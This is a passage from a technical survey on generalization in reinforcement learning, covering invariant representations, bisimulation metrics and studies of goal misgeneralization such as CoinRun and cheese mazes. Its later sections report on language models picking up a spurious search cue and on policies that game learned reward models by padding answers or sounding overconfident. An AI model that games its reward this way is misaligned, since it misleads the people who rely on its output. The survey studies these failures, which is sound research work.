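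Zhang, Lyle and colleagues tested the algorithm on three variables. The first two change at random from step to step, while the third is a noisy copy of the second's previous value. Using data from three environments, the algorithm selected the first two variables. A linear dynamics model using only these two had no generalization error when new environments set the third variable to arbitrary values. The error of a model using all three grew with the size of the intervention, because any nonzero weight on the third variable passes the change into the prediction.

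### Learning the abstraction from images

With images, the agent has to construct the variables. The nonlinear version of the method uses a shared encoder $\phi$ for the hidden state and a separate encoder $\psi_e$ for whatever is particular to environment $e$. One shared model predicts the next shared features, and an environment-specific model predicts the rest. A decoder combines the two predictions into a prediction of the next image, while the reward model sees only the shared features. Finally, a classifier $C$ tries to identify the environment from $\phi(x)$. The encoder minimizes

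$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C\, H\big(C(\phi(x))\big)$$

where $J_D$ and $J_R$ are the squared errors for the next image and the reward, $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ are weights, and $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier is reduced to guessing. The decoder needs the background color from one of the encoders, and the last term pushes that information out of the shared one.

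That last term is a form of feature matching, so it has the weakness described earlier for label shift. If the robot usually starts near the charger in one building and far from it in another, its position helps identify the building. The term then discourages the shared encoder from keeping the position, even though the task depends on it. An agent's own policy can create the same imbalance by visiting different states in different environments.

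Three experiments used simulated control tasks:

- **Background colors:** The method learned to predict the motion of a running robot from images with two background colors. On two new colors, its error was lower than that of a model trained on the pooled images, a version trained on one color, and IRM. The error of IRM started much higher and fell very slowly, and the researchers found it "very brittle to tune in practice".
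- **Camera angles:** An imitator learned from images of the same robot taken from two angles. On a third angle, its error in predicting the expert's actions grew during training, but much more slowly than the errors of the single-environment and pooled baselines.
- **Correlated noise:** In a version of CartPole where the pole must first swing up, the observation included a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The true variable was slightly noisy and the copy was not, which made the copy attractive. The method had a far smaller gap between training and test rewards than ordinary training on both environments or IRM applied to the value estimates.

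These small tests use only two training environments, and each varies one simple factor. They still show that the environment labels helped, since the same method did worse when trained on a single background.

A learned abstraction is only approximate. If its largest error in predicting rewards is $\epsilon_R$ and its largest error in predicting the next representation is $\epsilon_D$, its estimate of any action value under a suitably smooth policy is wrong by at most

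$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma L\, \epsilon_D}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ measures how quickly values change with the representation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 alone can produce a value error of 1. Both errors are maxima over all observations, including those of unseen environments, so a low average error in training does not establish the guarantee.

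### Bisimulation as a distance

Exact bisimulation is fragile because an arbitrarily small difference in reward puts two states in different groups. A bisimulation metric replaces the groups with a distance:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1 - c)\,\big|R(s_i, a) - R(s_j, a)\big| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i, a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j, a);\, d\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is between 0 and 1, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. This is the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition is recursive because $W_1$ measures distance using $d$. Bisimilar states have distance zero.

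Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this metric into a training objective called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It draws pairs of observations from past experience and adjusts the encoder until the distance between their representations $z_i$ and $z_j$ matches a target:

$$J(\phi) = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid z_i, a_i),\, \hat{P}(\cdot \mid z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

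The rewards $r$ come from the actions the agent took. A learned model $\hat{P}$ predicts the next representation as a Gaussian, and the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between two Gaussians has a simple formula.

In this example, the corridor robot's policy is to always go right, its moves always succeed, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Reaching the charger ends the task. The target distance between two images of cell 4 with different wall colors is 0. The target distance between cells 3 and 4 is 1.9, which is 1 for the difference in immediate reward plus 0.9 for the difference in what follows. Unlike the nonlinear method above, DBC needs neither environment labels nor a decoder that reconstructs the image.

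If $c \ge \gamma$, the metric also bounds differences in optimal value: two states at distance $d$ have optimal values that differ by at most $d/(1 - c)$. The bound is much looser for a simplified MDP that merges nearby states, because merging states within a distance $\epsilon$ can change the optimal values by up to $2\epsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$. With $c = \gamma = 0.99$, this is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

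Zhang, McAllister and colleagues show that the metric's groups correspond to the causal ancestors of the reward. A representation learned for walking should therefore also work for running, which depends on the same factors, but not for picking up objects, because it leaves out information about them. In their tests, an encoder trained on walking transferred to standing and running.

In robot-control tasks with plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When natural videos played behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than the reconstruction-based and contrastive methods. A DBC agent trained with moving colored circles in the background also transferred to natural videos without further training. In a driving simulator, DBC traveled 179 meters on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no separate objective for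 the representation, and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and its own next representation. However, DeepMDP's crashes were less severe than DBC's.

### What the distance adds

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) reversed the ranking in a much larger comparison, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, which tested five methods based on such distances, along with SAC and DeepMDP, on 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP were strong baselines. Grayscale video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier work, were barely harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background.

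Much of the success of the better methods came from other components, such as layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input to a standard mean and spread. The table gives average rewards out of a possible 1,000, without and with layer normalization, on three tasks where the agent receives measurements of a robot instead of images. SimSR, the best distance-based method on such tasks, already had its own form of normalization.

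| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 635 → 535 | 348 → 776 | 24 → 343 | 761 → 762 |
| Quadruped, run | 234 → 484 | 381 → 891 | 220 → 291 | 847 → 833 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 178 → 496 | 168 → 926 | 98 → 96 | 885 → 917 |

With normalization, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR, and SimSR itself depended heavily on predicting its own next representation.

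Reward alone does not show whether an encoder ignores noise, so Luo and colleagues also measured this directly. The denoising factor compares the average distance between representations of the same state under different noise, $D_{\text{same}}$, with the average distance between randomly chosen observations, $D_{\text{random}}$:

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}} + D_{\text{same}}}$$

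If these distances are 3 and 1, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that removes all noise scores 1. A second encoder, trained on a SAC agent's data without influencing the agent, was used to isolate the effect of the distance objective. Training this encoder on distances removed some noise, but training it to predict its own next representation removed more. Adding the distance objective to self-prediction generally brought no further gain.

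Part of the problem is the distance these methods estimate. The original metric takes the maximum over all actions, which is hard to compute, so practical versions compare only what happens under the current policy. Suppose the robot goes right when it sees a blue wall and left when it sees a red one. Two images of the same cell with different wall colors then lead to different rewards, so their distance is positive and training favors keeping the wall color in the representation. A policy that relies on a spurious feature can therefore preserve that feature in its representation. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even when the policy is optimal.

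Their tests with new backgrounds also show that varied training data matters. All the methods struggled when training used one still image as the background and testing used another. Because the background never changed during training, nothing in the agent's experience separated it from the task. Performance dropped much more with unseen color videos than with unseen grayscale ones. The study covers mainly simulated movement tasks with one underlying algorithm. It used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for plain and grayscale backgrounds, so other settings might change some of the rankings.

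*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation objective to a world model that predicts future representations, and aims to keep irrelevant visual features out of planning. Its bisimulation distance also depends on the current policy. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) replaces reward with controllability, so that the representation captures what the agent's actions can affect over time. Such a representation could keep objects that the training reward ignores, but it might lose important things the agent cannot control, such as a traffic light.

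### Invariance of the best action

Bisimulation preserves more than a policy needs. Two situations can call for the same action even though their future rewards differ. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, therefore apply the idea of IRM directly to actions. If $J_e$ is the expected total reward in environment $e$, their objective is

$$\max_{\Phi,\, \pi} \sum_e J_e(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar{\pi}} J_e(\bar{\pi} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

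Invariant policy optimization (IPO) adapts IRM by replacing the final layer with a policy and risk with reward. Instead of a gradient penalty, it uses a game. Each environment has its own policy, but the agent always acts on the average of these policies. IPO updates the policies in turn, each to increase the reward that the average earns in that policy's environment. The game reaches equilibrium when changing any one environment's policy alone can't increase the average's reward in that environment. Under mild conditions, these equilibria correspond to the invariant policies.

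The clearest result comes from a linear control problem with a 20-dimensional state. The observation contains the full state, encoded the same way in every environment, plus 1,000 distracting numbers, each a mixture of the same state variables that changes between environments. The table gives the cost in new environments (lower is better).

| Training environments | Pooled training | Pooled training, two-layer policy | IPO | Best policy given the true state |
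|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 32.1 |

IPO did best at every size but remained well short of the ideal. This shortfall is expected from the results on how many environments IRM needs, since there were far fewer environments than distracting dimensions. Training $\Phi$ helped little compared with passing the observation unchanged to the policies, so most of the gain came from the game.

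The other gains were smaller. In a grid world, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys, which the observation encodes as 0 and 1, and was then tested with gray keys, encoded as 5. IPO and PPO both earned an average reward of 0.94 in training. With gray keys, IPO earned 0.85 and PPO 0.80. PPO's results had a standard deviation of 0.12 over ten runs, so the difference in averages could be due to chance, although IPO was more consistent.

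Simulated robots also learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1. At a friction of 1.5, those trained with IPO succeeded in 81% of trials and those trained with PPO in 78%, again with wide variation between runs. Their techniques differed more clearly. All five IPO robots hooked the handle as intended, while three of the five PPO robots pushed with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors.

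### Augmentation, more levels and separate networks

Data augmentation creates variation artificially by changing an observation in ways that should not matter, such as cropping it or altering its colors. One can then penalize the agent if the change affects its action probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid g(x))\big)$$

Here $g$ is the alteration, and the KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The method uses the designer's knowledge instead of environment labels, so the choice of $g$ is critical. For example, recoloring would be harmful in a game where only the green key opens the door.

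Randomized levels vary the situation as well as its appearance. A program generates a new layout for each level, so features that identify one level become less useful as the number of levels grows. However, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents trained by standard methods needed many thousands of environments before they generalized. Sonar and colleagues regard randomization as complementary to IPO, because it could supply the varied training environments that IPO needs.

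The network that estimates value is another source of spurious features. Two levels may require the same jump, but one may end soon afterward while the other offers many more rewards. Their values differ, so a value network can reduce its prediction error by using the background to identify each level. If the policy shares that network's representation, it receives those level-specific features too. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore uses separate networks. Its DAAC method trains the policy network to predict advantages instead of values, and IDAAC also discourages features that reveal how far an episode has progressed.

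The paper compares these approaches on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. The table gives average scores on held-out levels for five of the games. UCB-DrAC selects augmentations automatically, PLR replays the training levels the agent can learn the most from, and PPG trains the policy and value function in alternating phases.

| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | PLR | PPG | DAAC | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
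| BigFish | 3.7 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 47.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| FruitBot | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 27.9 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Ninja | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Every method beat PPO on all five games, but none was best on every game. Separate networks had a large advantage on BigFish and almost none on FruitBot. The held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so these scores measure generalization to new levels from the same distribution. They do not show what would happen if a correlation present in all the training levels reversed.

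### Shortcuts in CartPole

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, tested a correlation that breaks completely. They added eight features to CartPole's four state variables. In training, the added features indicated the best action, and in the test they were pure noise. One PPO agent received all 12 features, and the other received only the original four. The table gives average rewards in training conditions, then in the test.

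| Pole | All 12 features | Four core features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 → 15 | 500 → 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 → 23 | 487 → 487 |
| Three times as heavy | 490 → 14 | 346 → 347 |

The first agent lost more than 95% of its reward in all three versions, even though the four variables it needed were still available and accurate. With the heavy pole, it had also done much better than the other agent in training, so selecting agents by training reward would have favored the one that used the shortcut.

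The survey calls the second agent causal, but the researchers removed the spurious features by hand. The experiment therefore measures how much relying on shortcuts harms an agent and how much knowing which features to exclude helps it, but does not test any method for finding those features.

Another experiment in the survey moved agents from clean images to distracting ones. After up to 10,000 further training steps in the new conditions, the average score rose from −43 to −13 in a car-racing game and from −1,227 to −1,101 in a pendulum task. The survey reports no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the causal design.

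### Partial observations and changing dynamics

Several parts of the supervised theory also apply to block MDPs. The environments must vary in their spurious features, the relation of interest must stay fixed, and the right variables can't be identified from too few interventions. But the agent also needs observations that determine the state, and transitions that are the same in every environment.

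Suppose cell 2 in one building looks exactly like cell 4 in another. If the two cells have values of 0 and 1 and occur equally often, any single estimate between 0 and 1 for that image has an average error of 0.5. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind that holds for every representation. DBC leaves the problem open and combines several recent frames into one observation. An agent with a longer memory can tell the cells apart, but it must then learn from histories, which can also contain misleading correlations.

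Changing dynamics cause a different problem. On a wet floor, position and speed still matter to a moving robot, but the same action has a different result. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction would still find the correct variables, but they would no longer form a model-irrelevance abstraction across the environments. The agent also needs to know the friction. Since friction identifies the environment, a classifier term that removes information about the environment would also remove what the agent needs to adapt.

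*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to infer these conditions from experience. During training, one policy receives the true context $c$, such as a car's weight and power, through an encoder that outputs $z = \psi(c)$. A second policy receives only the last 50 observations and actions, $h$, and learns to estimate $z$ by minimizing $(z - \hat{z}(h))^2$. Only the second policy is needed after training. SPARC trains the two policies together, whereas an earlier method, RMA, trains them one after the other.

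SPARC was tested in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, which has about 500 cars. The agents trained on 80% of the cars and were tested on the most unusual 20%. The table gives the percentage of test cars that completed a lap, averaged over three runs.

| Information available in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
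| Observation and history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Observation and history (RMA) | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
| Observation and history (SPARC) | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Observation and true car specification | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

The policy given the true specification was the fastest on all three tracks with the training cars, but with the unusual cars it completed the fewest laps on two of the tracks. One possible reason is that an unusual specification is an input outside the training range. History did not always help either, since the policy without it was slightly faster than SPARC on the rallycross track. In simulated robots exposed to stronger winds than in training, SPARC beat a policy that was given the true wind on two of three tasks and did clearly worse on the third.

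After an update changed the game's physics, fewer than 5% of the unusual cars failed to complete a lap when driven by SPARC without retraining, compared with around 10% for the policy that was given the cars' specifications. The specifications did not describe the new physics, but the recent history that SPARC used reflected its effects on the car.

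## Agents that learn a stand-in for the intended goal or cue

The methods for learning state representations need training environments in which the spurious features vary. Suppose instead that every training level of a video game has a coin at its right-hand end. A policy that heads for the coin and a policy that simply heads right then take the same actions, so they earn the same expected reward in every training environment $e$:

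$$J_e(\pi_{\text{coin}}) = J_e(\pi_{\text{right}})$$

Any objective computed from these rewards, such as their sum, minimum or variance, has the same value for both policies. An invariance penalty cannot distinguish between them either, because in every level the right-hand end predicts the reward as reliably as the coin does. The task is therefore underspecified, and training may produce either policy.

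Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This can happen even when the reward function is correct. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

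### CoinRun and the mazes

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always against a wall at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin, because training on varied levels had taught them to navigate without teaching them to seek it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

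An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes, so the test reward alone can be misleading. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and added a test in which the coin was invisible. The original agents earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible. But agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere. Training therefore needed only enough coin positions to separate the coin from the end of the level, not every possible position.

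Langosco and colleagues also tested three kinds of maze:

| Maze | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent goes to the corner |
| Line and gem | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | The agent goes to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before it opens the last chest |

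Training needed more variation in the cheese maze than in CoinRun to stop the agent from relying on location. The agent still used location as a guide when the cheese appeared at random within a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large. In the maze with keys and chests, collecting keys and opening chests were not perfectly correlated in training. The agent needed keys to get the reward, and it had chances to collect them more often than it received the reward.

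In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, and found that shape usually determined which new objects the agents pursued. The preference for the yellow gem in the earlier experiment suggests the opposite, that color matters more than shape. Knowing that two features are confounded is therefore not enough to predict which one an agent will follow.

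An agent can also cause the shift itself. In a grid world by Shah and colleagues, apples give reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields then is sensible. In 200-step episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields instead of apples after they had destroyed all the monsters, while agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. The original correlation came from the length of the episodes, whereas in policy confounding it comes from the path the agent chooses.

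Observing the reward does not necessarily correct an agent's behavior. Another agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following the new partner, even though its observations included the negative rewards.

### Which features the agents use

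A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin might be heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the value of each state. Here the critic shared most of its network with the policy but learned a different stand-in for the coin. It gave the highest values to states just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

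Maps of which pixels influence a network may not reveal that an agent relies on a stand-in. In the game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position indicates where the ball is. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent whose importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a player trying to get the ball past its opponent. But the agent could no longer return the ball when the opponent was hidden. The maps showed that the opponent mattered but not what the agent used it for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found similar failures across many Atari games, mostly in variants that make the task easier.

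Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the cheese-maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. They selected 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so the cheese did influence its choices. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby.

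About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. The network therefore encodes the position of the cheese and uses it. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to draw the agent toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

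The corner and the cheese both influence this agent, and its failures come at least partly from how it weighs them. The agent resembles the image classifiers that learned the core feature but gave too much weight to the spurious one.

### Inferring the goal without new rewards

If the training rewards fit two goals, one response is to identify both and ask which was intended. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, did this with an algorithm called ACE:

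1. The agent trains as usual on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards.
3. ACE compares these observations with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and produces two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end and the other reaching the coin.
4. A person looks at an example image for each candidate and picks the intended one.
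5. The agent trains in the new levels using the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates. The table gives the share of levels with randomly placed coins in which each agent got the coin.

| Agent | Coin collected |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule of always moving right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.4% |
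| ACE with the human choice | 71.7% |

The gain is clear with 50,000 test levels, but the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of them. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot examine how it arrived at the two candidates. The method also had access to levels, without their rewards, in which the coin was away from the right-hand end. A person then chose between the candidates, which supplied the one piece of information that the training rewards lacked. Pursuing both candidates avoids that choice, but it works only when the two goals don't interfere with each other.

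### Choosing levels by regret

Sometimes the training levels do include cases that separate the two goals, but too few to matter. Suppose that an agent following the wrong goal earns the full reward of 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in separating levels, which make up 1% of the total. Its average reward is 0.99, so better behavior could add only 0.01. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

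$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. In the example, regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in separating ones. An adversary that picks levels with high regret would therefore show the agent only separating levels until it changed its behavior.

They prove two results about training that gets within $\epsilon$ of the best value of its objective. If the share of separating levels is at most $\epsilon$, maximizing the average reward can produce a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal. Minimizing the highest regret cannot produce such a policy, because the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. Any policy within $\epsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every level, and is therefore within $\epsilon$ of optimal on every possible mixture of levels.

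Like Group DRO, this is worst-case training. But regret is measured against the best achievable reward, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing unsolvable levels. The adversary can also choose any level the simulator can produce, including ones that are very rare in ordinary training.

The experiments used three grid worlds, with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training distribution. To succeed, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% separating levels when the cheese was usually in a corner, 1% when it was usually on a dish, and 10% in a version of keys and chests. The regret-based adversaries were PLR, which stores and replays levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also makes small edits to them. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. ACCEL did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested,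 as long as it was given the best achievable reward in each level.

That reward is normally unknown, so a practical version uses the highest reward the agent has earned in the level instead. In keys and chests, the separating levels have few chests, and the agent rarely earned a high reward there by chance. This made the estimates misleading, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When there were no separating levels, the adversary had none to replay, and ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them. The approach also requires the reward to be correct in the separating levels.

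### A cue for web search

For a language model, the stand-in can be a few words in the prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 mathematics questions, where Python helps. In each main experiment, they added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

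On this training set, searching when the cue is present and searching when the question is factual produce the same behavior. To tell the two policies apart, Yang and colleagues gave the trained model mathematics questions with and without the cue. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate, first after ordinary training and then after training with an extra reward described below. The mathematics questions used in training came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school problems.

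| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, extra reward | GSM8K, extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line imitating a web index entry | 19.9 | 39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 7.7 | 20.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| An instruction to put the answer between tags | 21.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

In the largest case, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. When the model had trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue at test time changed the rate by less than 2 points.

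A needless search often carries no penalty because the model can ignore the result and still answer correctly. But one cue, the answer-tag instruction, lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%. The search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so needless searches probably don't explain the whole 11.8-point drop.

The same design had no comparable effect on the use of Python. Yang and colleagues added code-like cues, such as the header of a programming notebook, to the mathematics questions and then tested the model on factual ones. The cues raised Python use by at most 5.2 points, about as much as in models trained without them. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, since accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

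The effect also depended on the cue's meaning. Code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised the rate of needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. Search-like cues attached to the mathematics questions did not clearly increase the use of Python.

Accuracy on the two kinds of question started out about equal but improved during training for only one tool, so competence may not be quite the right explanation. A cue may become attached to whatever behavior the reward is strengthening at the time, regardless of how skilled the model already is. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it compared only two tools.

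Yang and colleagues then weakened the correlation between the answer-tag cue and the need for a search by varying the share of cued training examples that called for one. The table again gives the added searches in percentage points.

| Share of cued examples | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 21.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

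Exceptions in 20% of the cued examples did not prevent the shortcut, whereas randomly placed coins in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. The share of exceptions that is enough in one task is a poor guide to the share needed in another.

For the extra reward, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary. Each unnecessary call lowers the reward by 0.5, so a correct answer after two such calls earns zero. This removed almost all searches on mathematics questions, with or without the cue, and did not lower accuracy. However, the comparison covers only mathematics, so it does not show whether the model still searches when a factual question requires it. The method also depends on GPT-5 Nano correctly identifying when a tool is necessary, which is information the original reward lacked.

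Each result comes from a single training run of 30 steps. The effects of the search cues are much larger than the differences in the control runs, so the shortcut is probably real, but the exact effect sizes are less certain. For example, the web-index cue had a stronger effect on GSM8K than on DeepMath, while the answer-tag cue had a stronger effect on DeepMath. The apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is based on one run at each level, for one cue. The researchers also inserted the cues, so the study does not show how often ordinary training data contain correlations this strong.

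### Reward models that score length

In the coin and search examples, the reward was correct as far as it went. Training on human preferences adds another place for a stand-in to enter, because the reward itself comes from a learned model. A reward model gives a score $s(q, a)$ to an answer $a$ to a question $q$. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, usually by fitting

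$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2) = \sigma\big(s(q, a_1) - s(q, a_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Suppose people prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be longer. A model that adds 0.5 to the score for every 100 words predicts that an answer with 200 extra words will win 73% of the time. If that is roughly how often such answers win in the data, length fits the preferences well. But a language model trained to maximize this score can raise it by padding its answers. It then produces long answers that are no more thorough, which were rare in the data. Unlike the agent that misses the coin, it earns a high reward for doing so.

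*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that tries to break such correlations with additional training pairs. Crome uses a language model to identify attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers so that one attribute is better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the score.

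This method does not require a list of spurious features in advance. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The method depends on the language model choosing the right attributes and changing little else when it rewrites an answer.

Other methods change the reward model's internal features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates them into a causal part and a non-causal part. In a test with an artificial correlation between flattering phrases and preference, the reward model's accuracy fell by an average of only 1.7 points in distribution and 1.1 points out of distribution. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons when the model is in use, without changing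 its training. It uses just 500 validation examples to choose among 16,807 combinations of how many neurons to adjust for each of five biases, so some combinations could score well by chance.

Corrections can also make bias worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction to reward models already trained to have no length bias. In one test, the rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44, and in three others it did not change significantly.

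Even a correction that removes the length bias may shift the problem to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a reward model while subtracting a length penalty from the reward. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice questions, where it stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. The experiment used four random seeds for each penalty strength.

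This happened because length and expressed confidence both raised the learned reward. Once length no longer raised it, confidence became the easier way to a high score. A fixed set of test answers may not reveal this shift, because the language model later produces answers unlike those in the test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all score the same on the fixed test set, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in it. None of the 30 published works they surveyed provided the evidence needed to rule out the two failures.

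They recommend also testing the answers produced by optimizing against the corrected reward, and measuring several possible biases at once. Crome's evaluation partly follows this advice by including tests in which the reward model selects the best of many generated answers. The gains held up as the number of answers grew.

### What the word "goal" adds

One could describe all these cases without the word "goal" by saying that a policy depends on one feature when its designer intended another. The definition used by Shah and colleagues applies when a model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behavior fits some other task, whether or not the model has an internal goal. They extend it to image classifiers, including one that detects snow instead of wolves, where "goal" just means the feature the classifier detects.

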